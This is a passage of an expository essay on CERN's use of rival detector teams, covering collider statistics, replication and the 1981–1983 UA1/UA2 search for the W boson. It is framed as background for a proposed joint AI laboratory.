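# Rival detectors at CERN, from UA1 and UA2 to ATLAS and CMS, and the case for rival teams in a joint AI laboratory

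## Colliders, detectors and what counts as a discovery

CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, is an intergovernmental laboratory near Geneva that builds and runs particle accelerators. Since the early 1980s it has usually placed at least two detectors with overlapping aims on the same accelerator and had separate teams build and run them. UA1 and UA2 used CERN's collider in the 1980s, four detectors shared its successor, LEP, and ATLAS and CMS operate at the current one, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). Physicists call each team a collaboration, meaning a group of institutes, led by a spokesperson, that builds one detector and publishes its results jointly. ATLAS and CMS look for the same particles, compete to find them first and keep their analyses separate.

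Other laboratories have done the same. *Motivation for Two Detectors at a Particle Physics Collider* (Grannis and Montgomery, 2023) lists pairs of detectors at nearly every large collider since 1980, including CDF and DØ at the Tevatron, near Chicago. Until the 1970s a single experiment added little to the cost of an accelerator, so laboratories ran many, and each routinely served as a check on the others. Once detectors became expensive, laboratories had to choose to pay for a second one to keep that check. A few did not, and Belle II in Japan, for example, has no direct competitor.

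The practice interests people outside physics because some advocates of a joint AI laboratory, in which several states or companies would develop advanced AI together, take CERN as their model. Whether rival teams are worth copying depends on what they did for physics, and judging that requires knowing how physicists make discoveries and where they can go wrong.

### Making heavy particles

A collider turns energy of motion into mass. Physicists measure both in giga-electronvolts (GeV). A proton weighs about 1 GeV, the W boson about 80 and the Higgs boson about 125, so a collision must concentrate at least 80 GeV at one point to produce a W.

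Firing a beam at a stationary target is a poor way to make new particles, because the debris must keep the beam's forward momentum, and most of the energy goes into that motion. By the standard relativistic formula, a 270 GeV proton that strikes a proton at rest leaves only about 23 GeV for new particles. If two such beams meet head-on, the full 540 GeV is available in principle, which is why, as CERN's *A Nobel discovery* recounts, the search for the W and its partner the Z needed a collider. In practice, less energy is available because protons consist of quarks and gluons, and a violent collision involves one constituent from each proton, carrying only a fraction of that proton's energy.

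Heavy particles are also rare. Physicists express the likelihood of a process as a cross-section, measured in fractions of a barn, a unit of area. They express the amount of collision data as integrated luminosity, measured in inverse barns. Multiplying the two gives the expected number of events, each of which is the record of one collision. A process with a cross-section of 1 femtobarn should occur once, on average, in 1 inverse femtobarn of data. The collider that supplied UA1 and UA2 had delivered 28 inverse nanobarns by the end of 1982, according to CERN Courier's *Achievements with Antimatter* (1983). ATLAS used about 10.6 inverse femtobarns for its 2012 Higgs paper, roughly 380,000 times as much.

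In a ring, the beams can cross at several places, so two detectors can record separate collisions at the same time. A linear collider doesn't allow this, so two detectors there would have to take turns.

### Reconstructing a collision

W and Higgs bosons decay before they reach any instrument, so physicists infer them from the longer-lived particles they leave behind. CERN's *How a detector works* explains the order of the detector's layers around the collision point. The innermost layers are trackers, which register points along the path of each charged particle. A magnet bends these paths, and physicists calculate the momentum from the curvature. The momentum in GeV is roughly 0.3 times the field in tesla times the radius of the curve in metres.

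Magnetic fields hardly bend the paths of energetic particles. In UA1's 0.7 tesla field, a 40 GeV electron follows an arc with a radius of about 190 metres, which departs from a straight line by less than a millimetre over a metre of track. Physicists therefore also measure energy with calorimeters, which alternate layers of dense material, such as lead, with layers of a material that responds to passing particles. An electromagnetic calorimeter stops electrons and photons, and a hadronic calorimeter behind it stops particles made of quarks. Muons, heavier relatives of the electron, pass through both calorimeters and are detected in chambers on the outside.

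Neutrinos leave no mark in the detector. The colliding particles have almost no momentum across the beam line, so the sideways momenta of everything that comes out must cancel. The CMS collaboration infers neutrinos from an imbalance in the momenta it measures, called "missing transverse energy", and UA1 and UA2 recognised the W by a lone energetic electron with missing energy on the opposite side. A dead cell or a gap between modules also produces an imbalance, so the inference is only as reliable as the team's knowledge of its whole instrument.

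When all the decay products are visible, physicists can calculate the mass of the parent particle from their energies and directions. For two light particles with energies E₁ and E₂ and an angle θ between them, the formula is m² = 2E₁E₂(1 − cos θ). Physicists calculate m for every suitable event and plot the results in a histogram, where a new particle appears as a bump at its mass.

Most collisions are never recorded. Junk and Lyons (2020), in *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results*, report that about a billion collisions a second take place at the centre of ATLAS and of CMS, and that the data systems can record up to a thousand. A set of fast algorithms, called the trigger, selects which to keep. The rest are lost for good, so nobody can later use the same team's data to correct a bad choice.

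### Counting above background

Known processes and instrument faults produce events that look just like the signal. Physicists call these events background. A claim of discovery is a claim that the count exceeds what background alone would give, and its strength depends on how much the background count fluctuates. Suppose a team expects 100 background events in some part of its histogram. Random counts typically vary by about the square root of the expected number, here 10. An observed count of 130 would then be an excess of about three standard deviations, or 3 sigma, and 150 would be an excess of about 5 sigma. *Statistics for Searches at the LHC* (2013) gives the significance, to a first approximation, as the size of the signal divided by the standard deviation of the estimated background.

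Each value of sigma corresponds to the probability that background alone would fluctuate upward at least that far. The probability is about 1 in 740 for 3 sigma, 1 in 32,000 for 4 sigma and 1 in 3.5 million for 5 sigma. By convention, physicists call a result "evidence" from 3 sigma and a "discovery" from 5.

The 1 in 3.5 million is the chance of such data if there is no new particle, not the chance that there is no new particle, given such data. Junk and Lyons credit Lyons's granddaughter with an illustration of the difference: about half of all murderers may eat toast for breakfast, but very few people who eat toast are murderers.

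*The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) traces the 5-sigma threshold to a 1968 survey by the physicist Arthur Rosenfeld, who wanted to know why so many newly announced particles had failed to reappear. Nobody derived the threshold from first principles. Rosenfeld estimated that his field produced at least 100,000 potential bumps a year. At that rate, chance alone would produce hundreds of 3-sigma effects and several 4-sigma effects a year, but a 5-sigma effect only about once every 35 years. Physicists were also poor judges of their own plots. A program from that period hid an experimenter's real histogram among a hundred simulated ones that contained no signal. Its first user picked two of the simulated plots as significant and dismissed all the others, including his own.

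Junk and Lyons also argue that competing collaborations need a common threshold fixed in advance, because otherwise the credit goes to whichever has the lowest standards. This threshold therefore also limits what a team can gain by announcing early.

Lyons (2013), in *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma*, called a single threshold for every claim "far too blunt a tool" and suggested a scale, from 3 sigma for a process that established theory already predicts to more than 8 sigma for neutrinos that travel faster than light. The single threshold is arbitrary, but physicists still use it.

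### Local and global significance

Rosenfeld's argument also applies within a single search. If theory does not fix a particle's mass, the team has to scan a range of masses, and each additional mass is another chance for a fluctuation. In a histogram of 100 independent bins, there is about a 63% chance that at least one will show an excess with a probability below 1%. Physicists therefore quote both a local significance, for the one mass where the bump appeared, and a global significance, which allows for all the masses searched. The trial factor is the global probability of such a fluctuation divided by the local probability.

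For a smooth scan, the physicists Gross and Vitells estimate the trial factor as roughly 1 + N√(π/2)·Z, where Z is the local significance and N is the effective number of independent mass intervals. In their example N is 5.58, so a local significance of 5 sigma has a trial factor of about 36 and a global significance of about 4.3 sigma. For the Higgs boson, ATLAS reported 5.9 sigma locally and 5.1 sigma globally over masses from 110 to 600 GeV, which implies a trial factor of about 100.

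How far "elsewhere" extends is partly a matter of judgement. Grosso and colleagues point out that a graduate student may count only the range of one analysis, while a spokesperson could reasonably count every analysis in the collaboration and so find the same 3-sigma bump much less interesting. A second team testing a bump its rival has already located knows where to look, so it needs little or no trial factor. A moderate excess at the announced mass therefore means more than the same excess found by scanning.

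### Systematic error and blinding

Systematic errors, unlike chance fluctuations, come from the instrument, the method or the theory, and more data does not remove them. A calorimeter that reads 2% high will still read 2% high for the millionth electron. Teams correct for the errors they know of and use judgement to estimate the remaining uncertainty. Lyons calculates that in an analysis dominated by such uncertainties, underestimating them by a factor of two turns a true 2.5 sigma into an apparent 5 sigma, and makes the background explanation look some 20,000 times less likely than it is. An error nobody has thought of can produce a result of any significance. A 5-sigma result more or less rules out chance, so the remaining doubt is about mistakes.

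Some of those mistakes come from the analysts. A physicist who can see the bump growing or shrinking while choosing which events to keep will tend, without intending to, to favour the choices that make it grow. The usual defence is blinding, in which the team fixes its selection and method before looking at the data where a signal might appear, and tests them on simulated events or neighbouring regions of the histogram. Junk and Lyons also recommend it when several groups analyse the same data with different machine-learning tools and the collaboration could be tempted to publish the most striking answer. Blinding does not correct faults in the detector, such as a miscalibrated calorimeter.

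### The replication problem

In most sciences, another laboratory can repeat an experiment when a mistake is suspected. This isn't possible for the LHC, because no other machine reaches its energies and nobody will build another 27-kilometre ring to check a result. Reanalysing the recorded data is useful but limited, since, as Junk and Lyons write, "a flawed result, when reproduced, contains the same flaws." The nearest substitute for an outside laboratory is a second detector on the same machine.

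A second team records different collisions, so its statistical fluctuations are independent of the first team's. It also uses a separate detector, often deliberately designed to be different, with its own trigger, calibration, reconstruction software and event selection. Grannis and Montgomery suspect that the independent physicists matter more than the independent hardware, because two groups tend to solve the same problem differently. A single collaboration also has internal doubters, but they have somewhat less influence when thousands of authors must agree on one public statement.

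The Tevatron's two detectors, CDF and DØ, checked each other's results. In 2011 CDF reported a bump at 144 GeV, of a little more than 3 sigma, in events with a W boson and two jets of particles. DØ followed the same procedure closely and found no bump. In another case DØ was at fault. In 2008 it announced a particle called the Ω_b with a mass of 6,165 MeV (thousandths of a GeV). A year later CDF found what should have been the same particle at 6,054 MeV, a gap several times larger than the quoted uncertainties. At least one result had to be wrong, but it wasn't clear which until LHCb, a specialised detector at CERN, made a third measurement that agreed with CDF's. DØ never located its mistake, but conceded that physicists should disregard its observation.

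Grannis and Montgomery both belonged to DØ, the second detector at the Tevatron, and they collected examples rather than counting how often a rival's check changed a result. Their list includes cases where the check failed. DØ measured an asymmetry between two kinds of muon pair that differed from theory by 3.9 sigma, and controlled its instrumental errors by reversing the polarity of its magnets. CDF could not do the same, and the result remains unresolved. Differences in design make two detectors independent, but if the designs differ too much, one detector cannot be used to test the other's results.

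Two detectors at the same collider share an accelerator and a theory. Both teams receive the same beams, and both predict their backgrounds with the parton distribution functions, which describe how a proton's momentum divides among its quarks and gluons. Lyons notes that overconfidence in these functions can create a false sign that quarks have parts. Two teams that rely on the same faulty function can find the same false signal, so two agreeing results from one collider are weaker evidence than two from unconnected laboratories.

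### Who decides and who pays

*Organization and governance of the large LHC experimental collaborations* (Wells, 2022) describes how CERN and the physicists who build detectors divide their roles. As the host laboratory, CERN runs the accelerators, pays for them mainly from its member states' contributions, and decides which detectors may use them. Interested physicists form a provisional collaboration and propose an experiment. A committee of independent experts reviews the proposal, a Research Board under CERN's Director-General approves or rejects it, and the CERN Council, which represents the member states, makes the final decision through its medium-term plan.

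The institutes and the national agencies that fund them provide most of the detector. Hoecker (2026), in *The ATLAS Experiment at CERN*, explains that agencies generally promise a working component rather than a sum of money, so they are initially responsible for any overrun on it. They supervise the spending through a Resources Review Board that CERN chairs. CERN supplies the cavern, radiation protection, electricity, cooling and gas, and joins each collaboration as one member among many. Cid Vidal, in *LHC Cost*, uses a 2009 CERN guide to put CERN's share of the material budget at 14% for ATLAS and about 20% for CMS. These percentages exclude the salaries that institutes pay their staff and the cavern and services that CERN provides as host.

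The arrangement also limits what anyone can order the teams to do. *Designing for Reproducibility* (2019) cites an LHC spokesperson's remark that a collaboration, unlike a company, cannot dismiss physicists who refuse a task, because universities often employ them. CERN can refuse a detector a place on the ring, but most of the people who work on the detector report to other institutions.

Wells dates this division of costs to LEP, in the 1980s. CERN had a larger part in building the earlier UA1 and UA2 detectors. It took on the magnet and central tracking detector of UA1 and the large central calorimeter of UA2.

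## 1976–1981: Why CERN approved UA2 beside UA1

By 1976 most physicists accepted the electroweak theory, which treats electromagnetism and the weak nuclear force as parts of one interaction. The theory required two heavy particles that nobody had seen, the W and the Z. Di Lella and Rubbia (2015) recall in *The Discovery of the W and Z Particles* that the data then available put the mass of the W between 60 and 80 GeV and that of the Z between 75 and 92 GeV, too heavy for any accelerator then operating to produce. CERN was already planning LEP, an electron–positron collider ideal for the purpose, but it was more than ten years away.

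That year Carlo Rubbia, Peter McIntyre and David Cline proposed colliding protons with antiprotons in an existing large proton accelerator, which would avoid the need to build another large ring. An antiproton has the same mass as a proton and the opposite charge, so the magnets that steer protons round a ring also steer antiprotons round it in the opposite direction. CERN had just finished a large proton accelerator, the Super Proton Synchrotron (SPS). Fermilab, the American laboratory that later ran the Tevatron, also had one.

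### Turning the SPS into a collider

A quark carries on average about a sixth of its proton's momentum, so the collision energy had to be about six times the mass of the W or Z, which is 500 to 600 GeV. Di Lella and Rubbia also work out how many collisions the search needed. At that energy the cross-section for making a Z is about 1.6 nanobarns, and about 3% of Zs decay into an electron and a positron. To produce one such decay a day, the collider needed a luminosity (the collision rate per unit of cross-section) of 2.5 × 10²⁹ per square centimetre per second, which required about 3 × 10¹⁰ antiprotons a day.

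CERN's older Proton Synchrotron could make seven million antiprotons every 2.4 seconds, which was more than enough. But their directions and speeds varied so widely that CERN had to pack them at least 100 million times more densely before the SPS could hold them. It did this with stochastic cooling, which Simon van der Meer had devised at CERN some years earlier. An electrode measures how far a group of circulating particles lies, on average, from the ideal orbit. Its signal takes a shortcut across the ring to a device called a kicker, arriving at the same time as the particles, and the kicker pushes them back towards the orbit. Signals from neighbouring particles also disturb each particle. This disturbance grows with the square of the amplification, while the cooling grows only in proportion to it, so the cooling outweighs the disturbance if the amplification is low enough. In *The CERN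 Proton-Antiproton Colliding Beam Facilities*, Billinge and Crowley-Milling (1979) trace the revival of interest in such colliders to progress with stochastic cooling and to successful tests of another method, electron cooling, at Novosibirsk.

Darriulat (2004), UA2's spokesperson from 1978 to 1985, describes in *The W and Z particles* how CERN's management came to approve the proposal. The management had turned down other proton colliders because they might delay LEP. Rubbia's scheme avoided this objection because it needed no new collider ring and he could present it as an experiment, although Darriulat concedes that it needed an entire antiproton source. John Adams, the executive director-general, had only just completed the SPS and disliked the idea of altering it so soon for a collider that most accelerator experts expected to fail. CERN's other director-general, Léon Van Hove, was responsible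 for research. One of his reasons for taking the risk, quoted in Physics World, was to keep CERN's physicists from "repeating at improved level the experiments already done or in progress at Fermilab".

The collider could also have been built at Fermilab. Darriulat thinks Rubbia would most likely have taken the idea there if CERN had refused it, and that this threat carried a great deal of weight. Rubbia and his American colleagues had made concrete plans. *Proposal to an Antiproton Source for the Fermilab Accelerators*, by Cline, McIntyre and colleagues, proposed a small ring for collecting antiprotons, and the same group's *Search for New Phenomena* proposed a detector on Fermilab's ring to look for the W and Z. But Fermilab's director, Robert Wilson, was not interested, and Darriulat himself writes that the accelerator there was not performing well enough. By March 1979, however, Fermilab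 was planning its own collider, according to Physics Today's *CERN builds proton–antiproton ring; Fermilab plans one* (1979). Competition therefore sped up the search for the W and Z, but it was between laboratories and had its effect before UA2 existed.

In 1977 Franco Bonaudi, van der Meer and Bernard Pope did the study that led to the Antiproton Accumulator, the ring for cooling and storing antiprotons. Rubbia meanwhile led the detector study that became UA1. After a test ring showed that stochastic cooling worked, CERN approved the collider on 28 May 1978. CERN's *UA1 experiment approved* records that the Research Board accepted UA1 on 29 June. CERN approved UA2 in December. Physics Today put the cost of the collider, excluding the detectors, at about 91 million Swiss francs, then $50 million, which CERN took from its operating budget.

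### Replication and risk

UA1 alone could have found both particles, since it could detect their decays into electrons and into muons. *Maintaining the Balance between Unity and Disunity*, a historical paper on the two experiments, argues that CERN wanted a second detector partly as a substitute for replication by another laboratory. This fits CERN's position in 1978, when it wanted to find the particles before Fermilab did. If it succeeded, no other laboratory could repeat the measurement for some years. Fermilab's collider did not start operating until 1987.

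However, the paper cites no document from the time that gives this motive, and CERN also had a more ordinary reason to install several experiments. Laboratories had long done so routinely, as Grannis and Montgomery describe. Physics Today reported three other approved experiments besides the two large detectors. Europhysics News (1983) explains that CERN built two underground areas so that two major experiments could take data at once.

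The technical risk is better documented. Whenever two bunches of particles cross, they disturb each other's orbits. In an electron collider the particles radiate energy, which damps the disturbance, but protons at these energies radiate almost nothing. Di Lella and Rubbia recall that an extrapolation from electron machines implied a catastrophically low limit on how strongly the beams could interact. The SPS later ran at about 3,000 times that limit. Adding UA2 did not reduce this risk, because both detectors would have been useless if the beams had failed.

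UA2 was reasonable insurance against a failure of UA1. According to an account in CERN Courier, particle physicists generally did not believe that Rubbia's team could build UA1 in time, let alone operate it. The account describes UA2 as smaller and more focused. UA1's central tracker also needed very clean collisions, according to Darriulat, and nobody knew how much debris the new machine would produce. UA2 was simpler and less sensitive to debris.

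### Distrust of Rubbia

In *Distrust and Discovery* (2001), the historian John Krige argued that CERN's directors wanted independent replication because they did not trust Rubbia's judgement. He described Rubbia as revered for his intelligence but "notorious for jumping to premature conclusions". *Maintaining the Balance between Unity and Disunity* follows Krige and names Adams in particular as a sceptic. On this account, the management approved UA2 to make sure other physicists would believe the results.

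Adams's doubts about Rubbia are hard to separate from his doubts about the collider. Darriulat describes only his doubts about the collider, and the reason Physics World quotes from Van Hove concerns the collider, not the number of detectors. Krige arrived at CERN in autumn 1982, so he did not witness the decision he describes. The participants' recollections give his thesis little direct support. Di Lella and Rubbia date UA2's approval but give no reason for it. Darriulat, who had worked in Rubbia's group for about six years, mentions a condition about UA2's cost but none about checking UA1. He does say that UA2's physicists relished the rare occasions when they could proclaim that "the king was naked". But former colleagues have reasons to be tactful in print, so their silence is weak evidence against Krige.

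Distrust also explains why the teams worked separately. The technical risk does not explain this, because if UA2 had been only a reserve in case UA1 failed, the two teams could have shared their methods freely. According to *Maintaining the Balance between Unity and Disunity*, they exchanged no data, methods or detector designs except through informal channels, because CERN had set them up to compare results. They may have shared a good deal informally. Froidevaux, who had joined UA2 as a young physicist, recalls in *Il y a 40 ans* that from 1983 to 1985 members of both teams discussed everything in the CERN cafeteria, more as travelling companions than as rivals.

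Rubbia's reputation may owe something to an earlier race. In 1973 he was one of the leaders of E1A, a Fermilab experiment that competed with CERN's Gargamelle detector to find weak neutral currents, interactions in which a neutrino strikes a particle and remains a neutrino. Normally the neutrino turns into a charged particle such as a muon. Galison (1983), in *First neutral-current experiments*, shows how easily physicists could misread such an event. When the E1A team saw one with no muon, it first suspected that a muon had escaped at a large angle. The team wavered over whether the effect was real before confirming it in 1974. CERN's directors must have known about this, since their own laboratory's discovery was at stake. But neither Darriulat nor *Maintaining the Balance between Unity and Disunity* connects the episode with UA2, so the link is a conjecture. UA1's later mistaken claims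 make the worry about haste look sensible, but they came too late to be a reason for anyone in 1978.

### The contest for the second place

CERN approved UA2 on condition that it cost significantly less than UA1. Darriulat puts its cost at one third of UA1's. By his figure, adding UA2 increased spending on large detectors by about a third.

UA2 also had to beat a proposal from Samuel Ting, who had shared the 1976 Nobel Prize in Physics, for a detector that recorded only muons. Darriulat acknowledges that Ting's detector could have run in almost any conditions because muons are so penetrating. He places UA2 somewhere between Ting's detector and UA1 in its tolerance of background.

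Neither team could prove its case, because physicists had no software that could simulate backgrounds or a detector's response in detail, and the UA2 group had few test-beam measurements. Froidevaux remembers the contest as a free-for-all in which some of the arguments came out of a conjuror's hat. UA2, which had bet on electrons and jets, won the contest.

UA2 was a more useful check on UA1 than Ting's detector would have been, because it could detect electrons and Ting's could not. UA1 could measure the energy of a 40 GeV electron to about 2.5%, but the momentum of a 40 GeV muon only to about 20%, so its best measurements of the W were likely to come from electrons. Ting's detector would have been the safer choice if CERN had only wanted to guard against high background at the collider. Neither Darriulat nor Froidevaux claims that UA2's advantage as a check decided the choice.

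### The two designs

Di Lella and Rubbia describe both detectors as they stood for the first runs. The cost comparison below is Darriulat's.

| | UA1 | UA2 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | General-purpose | Electrons from W and Z decays; also suited to jets |
| Magnetic field | 0.7 tesla over 7 × 3.5 × 3.5 m | None around the collision point; fields in the two forward detectors and one side arm |
| Central tracker | Drift chambers 5.8 m long and 2.5 m across, with up to 180 points per track | Several cylindrical chambers, with a tungsten "preshower" layer to identify electrons |
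| Central calorimeter | 48 large electromagnetic elements, each wrapped round half the tracker; hadronic layers in the iron of the magnet | 240 small cells pointing at the collision point, each with an electromagnetic and a hadronic section |
| Energy resolution for electrons (E in GeV) | 0.15/√E | 0.14/√E |
| Muon detection | Drift tubes outside the magnet | None |
| Initial team | About 130 physicists | About 60 physicists |
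| Relative cost | 1 | About one third |

UA1's magnet let the team measure the momentum and charge of particles throughout the central tracker. UA2 could determine charge only in limited regions, which its designers chose because the W's decay asymmetry, the difference in direction between its positive and negative decay products, was greatest there. For most electrons, the UA2 team measured the energy with the calorimeter and used the preshower layer to confirm that the particle was an electron. An electron usually starts a shower of secondary particles in the preshower's tungsten and leaves a large signal in the chamber behind it, while most hadrons do not. Darriulat writes that UA2 was easier to design because the team could ignore some of the physics.

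Missing energy was easier to measure in UA1 because its calorimeters reached to within 0.2 degrees of the beam line, while UA2's left larger gaps. When Froidevaux compared the two experiments' data for a joint presentation in 1985, W decays were more clearly separated from background in UA1's. But Darriulat reports that UA2 measured jets better and determined the W and Z masses more accurately.

The UA2 team also misjudged the collider, expecting too little of it. The team left a 60-degree wedge of the central calorimeter open and put a magnetic spectrometer there, planning to make exploratory measurements while CERN tuned the machine. The collisions were very clean and the luminosity rose much faster than expected, so the team soon filled the wedge with calorimeter.

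### A control with a narrower purpose

*Maintaining the Balance between Unity and Disunity* describes UA1 as the leading experiment and UA2 as a control, and rejects the idea that either replicated the other. The designs support this description. UA2 could check UA1's findings in electrons and jets, including the masses of the W and Z, but not its findings in muons. It also could not check a particle's charge over most of its detector. UA1, by contrast, could test nearly everything that UA2 might report.

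This was enough for the W and Z, since both decay into electrons about as often as into muons. A different detector was also better than a copy in one respect, because debris that swamped UA1's tracker would have swamped an identical tracker too.

UA2 was less independent of CERN itself. In *CERN's Balancing Act Between Unity and Disunity*, Panoutsopoulos and Arabatzis (2021) apply the philosopher Ian Hacking's distinction between unity as singleness and unity as harmonious integration to the two experiments. UA1 and UA2 had the second kind of unity, as separate teams that shared a host, an accelerator and directors. A second team under the same directors is poorly placed to resist them when they want a discovery, and this became a practical problem when CERN announced the W in January 1983.

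CERN began excavating the caverns in 1979. According to Europhysics News, the Antiproton Accumulator had its first beam in July 1980, two years after approval, and the SPS produced its first proton–antiproton collisions in July 1981. UA1 was essentially working by that summer, despite predictions to the contrary, so CERN never needed UA2 as insurance against a late or failed UA1. UA2 recorded its first collisions in December 1981.

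## 1982–1983: The search for the W and Z

The collider's first run, at the end of 1981, delivered only about 0.2 inverse nanobarns of data, far too little to find a W. Both teams used the data to study jets, the narrow sprays of particles that appear when a quark or gluon flies out of a proton. Denegri (2003), in *When CERN saw the end of the alphabet*, recalls that his team, UA1, relied on tracks in its central detector and paid too little attention to clusters of energy in its calorimeters. UA2 used only its calorimeter, and at a conference in Paris in summer 1982 it showed clear pairs of back-to-back jets. Denegri concedes that this result was more telling than UA1's. UA1 based its later jet studies on calorimeters too, so physicists probably adopted the better method sooner than they would have with UA1 alone.

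The teams recorded their first Ws in November and December 1982. Arnison, Astbury and colleagues (1983) reported in *Experimental Observation of Isolated Large Transverse Energy Electrons with Associated Missing Energy* that UA1 had collected 18 inverse nanobarns of data, or about a billion collisions. Theorists predicted a cross-section of 0.5 to 0.6 nanobarns for making a W that decays into an electron and a neutrino, so about ten such decays should have occurred inside UA1, or one in every hundred million collisions.

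### The signature of a W

About 70% of Ws decay into a quark and an antiquark, which produce two jets. Ordinary collisions produce so many pairs of jets that neither team could have picked these decays out. Both teams therefore looked for Ws that decayed into an electron and a neutrino.

Most Ws move along the beam with little momentum across it, so the electron and neutrino from a decay have nearly equal and opposite transverse momenta (the components perpendicular to the beam). If the W has mass m and the electron leaves at an angle θ to the beam, as seen by an observer moving with the W, the electron's transverse momentum is p = (m/2) sin θ, which can't exceed m/2. Near 90 degrees sin θ hardly changes, so a wide range of angles gives a value of p just below this maximum. For a decay with no preferred direction, the number of electrons at each value of p is proportional to p/√(1 − 4p²/m²),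 which rises steeply as p approaches m/2. The result is called a Jacobian peak, and for a W of 80 GeV it lies at 40 GeV. Background falls quickly with energy, so a few electrons close to 40 GeV are strong evidence of a W.

The neutrino's momentum along the beam is unknown, because many particles escape down the beam pipe with unmeasured momentum. Physicists therefore cannot calculate the W's mass directly and instead use a "transverse mass", M² = 2p₁p₂(1 − cos φ), where p₁ and p₂ are the transverse momenta of the electron and the neutrino and φ is the angle between them across the beam. Apart from measurement errors, M is never larger than the W's mass, so each event gives a lower limit. One UA1 event had a 38 GeV electron almost opposite 40 GeV of missing energy, which gives M = 78 GeV.

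This depends on how well a team can measure missing energy. UA1's error in each transverse direction was about 0.4 times the square root of the total transverse energy in GeV. In an event with 80 GeV of transverse energy, the error was less than 4 GeV, so the team could easily recognise 40 GeV of missing energy.

### UA1's six candidates

UA1 began with 140,000 events that had set off its electron trigger. Arnison and colleagues report how many events remained after each step of the search in the central part of the calorimeter.

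| Requirement | Events left |
|---|---|
| More than 15 GeV of transverse energy in two neighbouring calorimeter modules (end caps included) | 28,000 |
| A well-measured track with more than 7 GeV of transverse momentum | 2,125 |
| The track points to a pair of modules with more than 15 GeV | 1,106 |
| Other tracks entering those modules add up to no more than 2 GeV | 276 |
| The position of the energy in the modules agrees with the track | 167 |
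| No more than 0.6 GeV in the hadronic calorimeter behind | 72 |
| The track's momentum agrees with the energy in the calorimeter | 39 |
| No jets, when physicists inspected each event on a screen | 5 |

The limit on other tracks removes jets, and the limit on hadronic energy removes most pions, the most common particles made of quarks.

None of these requirements concerned missing energy. Yet in each of the five events without jets, the missing transverse energy was about equal to the electron's and pointed the opposite way. The 34 events with jets or electron–positron pairs had almost no missing transverse energy.

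Another search started from the same 2,125 events but looked for missing energy first. Requiring an isolated track and more than 15 GeV of missing transverse energy left 70 events. Further checks left seven events without jets, including the five from the electron search. The other two looked like decays of a W into a tau, a heavier relative of the electron. According to Denegri, the missing-energy search came first, in December, using a method developed at Saclay, near Paris, and physicists at CERN did the electron search independently in the first weeks of January. He regards this redundancy as the key to UA1's success. Even before any comparison with UA2, UA1 therefore had a check against a mistake in one selection, but not against a fault in the detector, because both searches used the same recorded signals.

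UA1 found its sixth candidate in an electron search in the end caps of the calorimeter, but the team had doubts about it. A low-energy track near the electron could have been the other half of an electron–positron pair, and the muon detector showed some activity on the opposite side. The team published the event but left it out of the final analysis.

The UA1 team also looked for background that could imitate a W. In a test beam, about 0.3% of 40 GeV pions left so little energy in the hadronic calorimeter that they could pass for electrons. The team searched its data for isolated energetic pions that had not passed for electrons and found none, so it expected that essentially none had passed. It expected about 0.04 events from photons that turn into an electron–positron pair in which one particle goes undetected. The team called each background negligible and gave no total.

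The team measured the W's mass as 81 ± 5 GeV, against a theoretical prediction of 82 ± 2.4 GeV. A different fit, using only the electrons' energies, gave 74 ± 4 GeV. The two values are compatible, and the first method used more of the information in each event. But the team knew both values when it wrote the paper, and the one it adopted was closer to the prediction.

### UA2's four candidates

UA2 searched for the W in 19 inverse nanobarns of data from its central calorimeter and 16 from its two forward detectors. The team expected about four decays of a W into an electron (Banner, Battiston and colleagues, 1983, *Observation of Single Isolated Electrons of High Transverse Momentum*).

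In the central calorimeter, 363 events had a compact cluster of more than 15 GeV. In 96 of them, exactly one track pointed to the cluster. The team then required a large signal near that track in the preshower chamber and no other shower nearby, which left ten events. Finally, it compared the pattern of energy across the calorimeter's cells with patterns it had measured using electron beams, and three events matched. Physicists also examined all 363 events on a screen and chose the same three.

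The forward detectors supplied another 761 events. Four passed the selection, but in one the energy went too deep for an electron, so UA2 had six electrons in all. In four, the missing transverse momentum was more than 80% of the electron's, and these four were also the most energetic. The team estimated the background at less than 0.2 events above 25 GeV in the central calorimeter, and less than 0.2 above 15 GeV in the forward detectors. From these four events it calculated a W mass of 80 GeV, with an error of +10 or −6.

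UA2 measured missing momentum less well than UA1. When the team tested its measurement on ordinary events with jets, about 20% of them also seemed to be missing that much momentum. UA2's case therefore depended mainly on showing that the particles were electrons, whereas UA1 could identify the same W decays by either the electron or the missing energy. A fault in UA1 that created false missing energy would not have produced isolated electrons in UA2's data.

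Neither paper gives a significance in sigma. With so few events, both teams argued that no known background could explain them and that the number of events and the measured mass agreed with theory. The theory had already predicted the mass to within a few GeV, so the teams did not have to allow for a wide range of possible masses.

UA2 had just enough data to confirm or contradict UA1's claim. A team that expects four events has only about a 2% chance of finding none, so finding none would have cast serious doubt on the claim.

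### January 1983

Journalists around the world were already writing about the search. According to Di Lella and Rubbia, British prime minister Margaret Thatcher asked CERN's Director-General to tell her personally about the discovery of the W and Z before he told the public. Both teams reported to a workshop in Rome in January, where UA2 described its search as preliminary.

On Thursday 20 January, UA1 presented its six events at a seminar at CERN. The historian Krige was in the audience for Rubbia's talk, according to Crease in *CERN, the US and the W* (2004). UA2 held its seminar on Friday 21 January. Di Lella and Rubbia give that date, and Di Lella again places UA2's seminar a day after UA1's in *The Discovery of the W and Z Bosons* (2025). Both accounts rely partly on Di Lella, who was a member of UA2.

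The journal Physics Letters received UA1's paper on Sunday 23 January. On Tuesday 25 January Herwig Schopper, then CERN's Director-General, announced the discovery of the W at a press conference. UA2's paper reached the journal on 15 February, 23 days after UA1's. The papers appeared in the issues of 24 February and 17 March, respectively.

CERN's announcement was bolder than either paper. Neither title mentions the W. Arnison and colleagues wrote that their events fitted the hypothesis of a W well, and Banner and colleagues wrote that theirs were consistent with it. Rubbia (1983) gave his talk on the same 18 inverse nanobarns of data an equally cautious title, *Search for single high transverse momentum electrons from proton-antiproton collisions*. UA1 did not obtain clear evidence of how the particle interacts until the spring, when it recorded another 54 decays into electrons, which according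 to Denegri showed the W's decay asymmetry unmistakably.

### Schopper's press conference

Schopper sat between the two spokespersons, Rubbia and Darriulat. *Maintaining the Balance between Unity and Disunity* describes an intense dispute that month between UA1 and UA2 over whether their results amounted to a discovery, and members of each team also disagreed among themselves. The paper quotes Krige's view that Schopper put Darriulat on the stage to dispel doubts about UA1. According to Krige, Darriulat was not fully convinced but went along with it out of loyalty to CERN, and his main role was "to reassure, not to celebrate".

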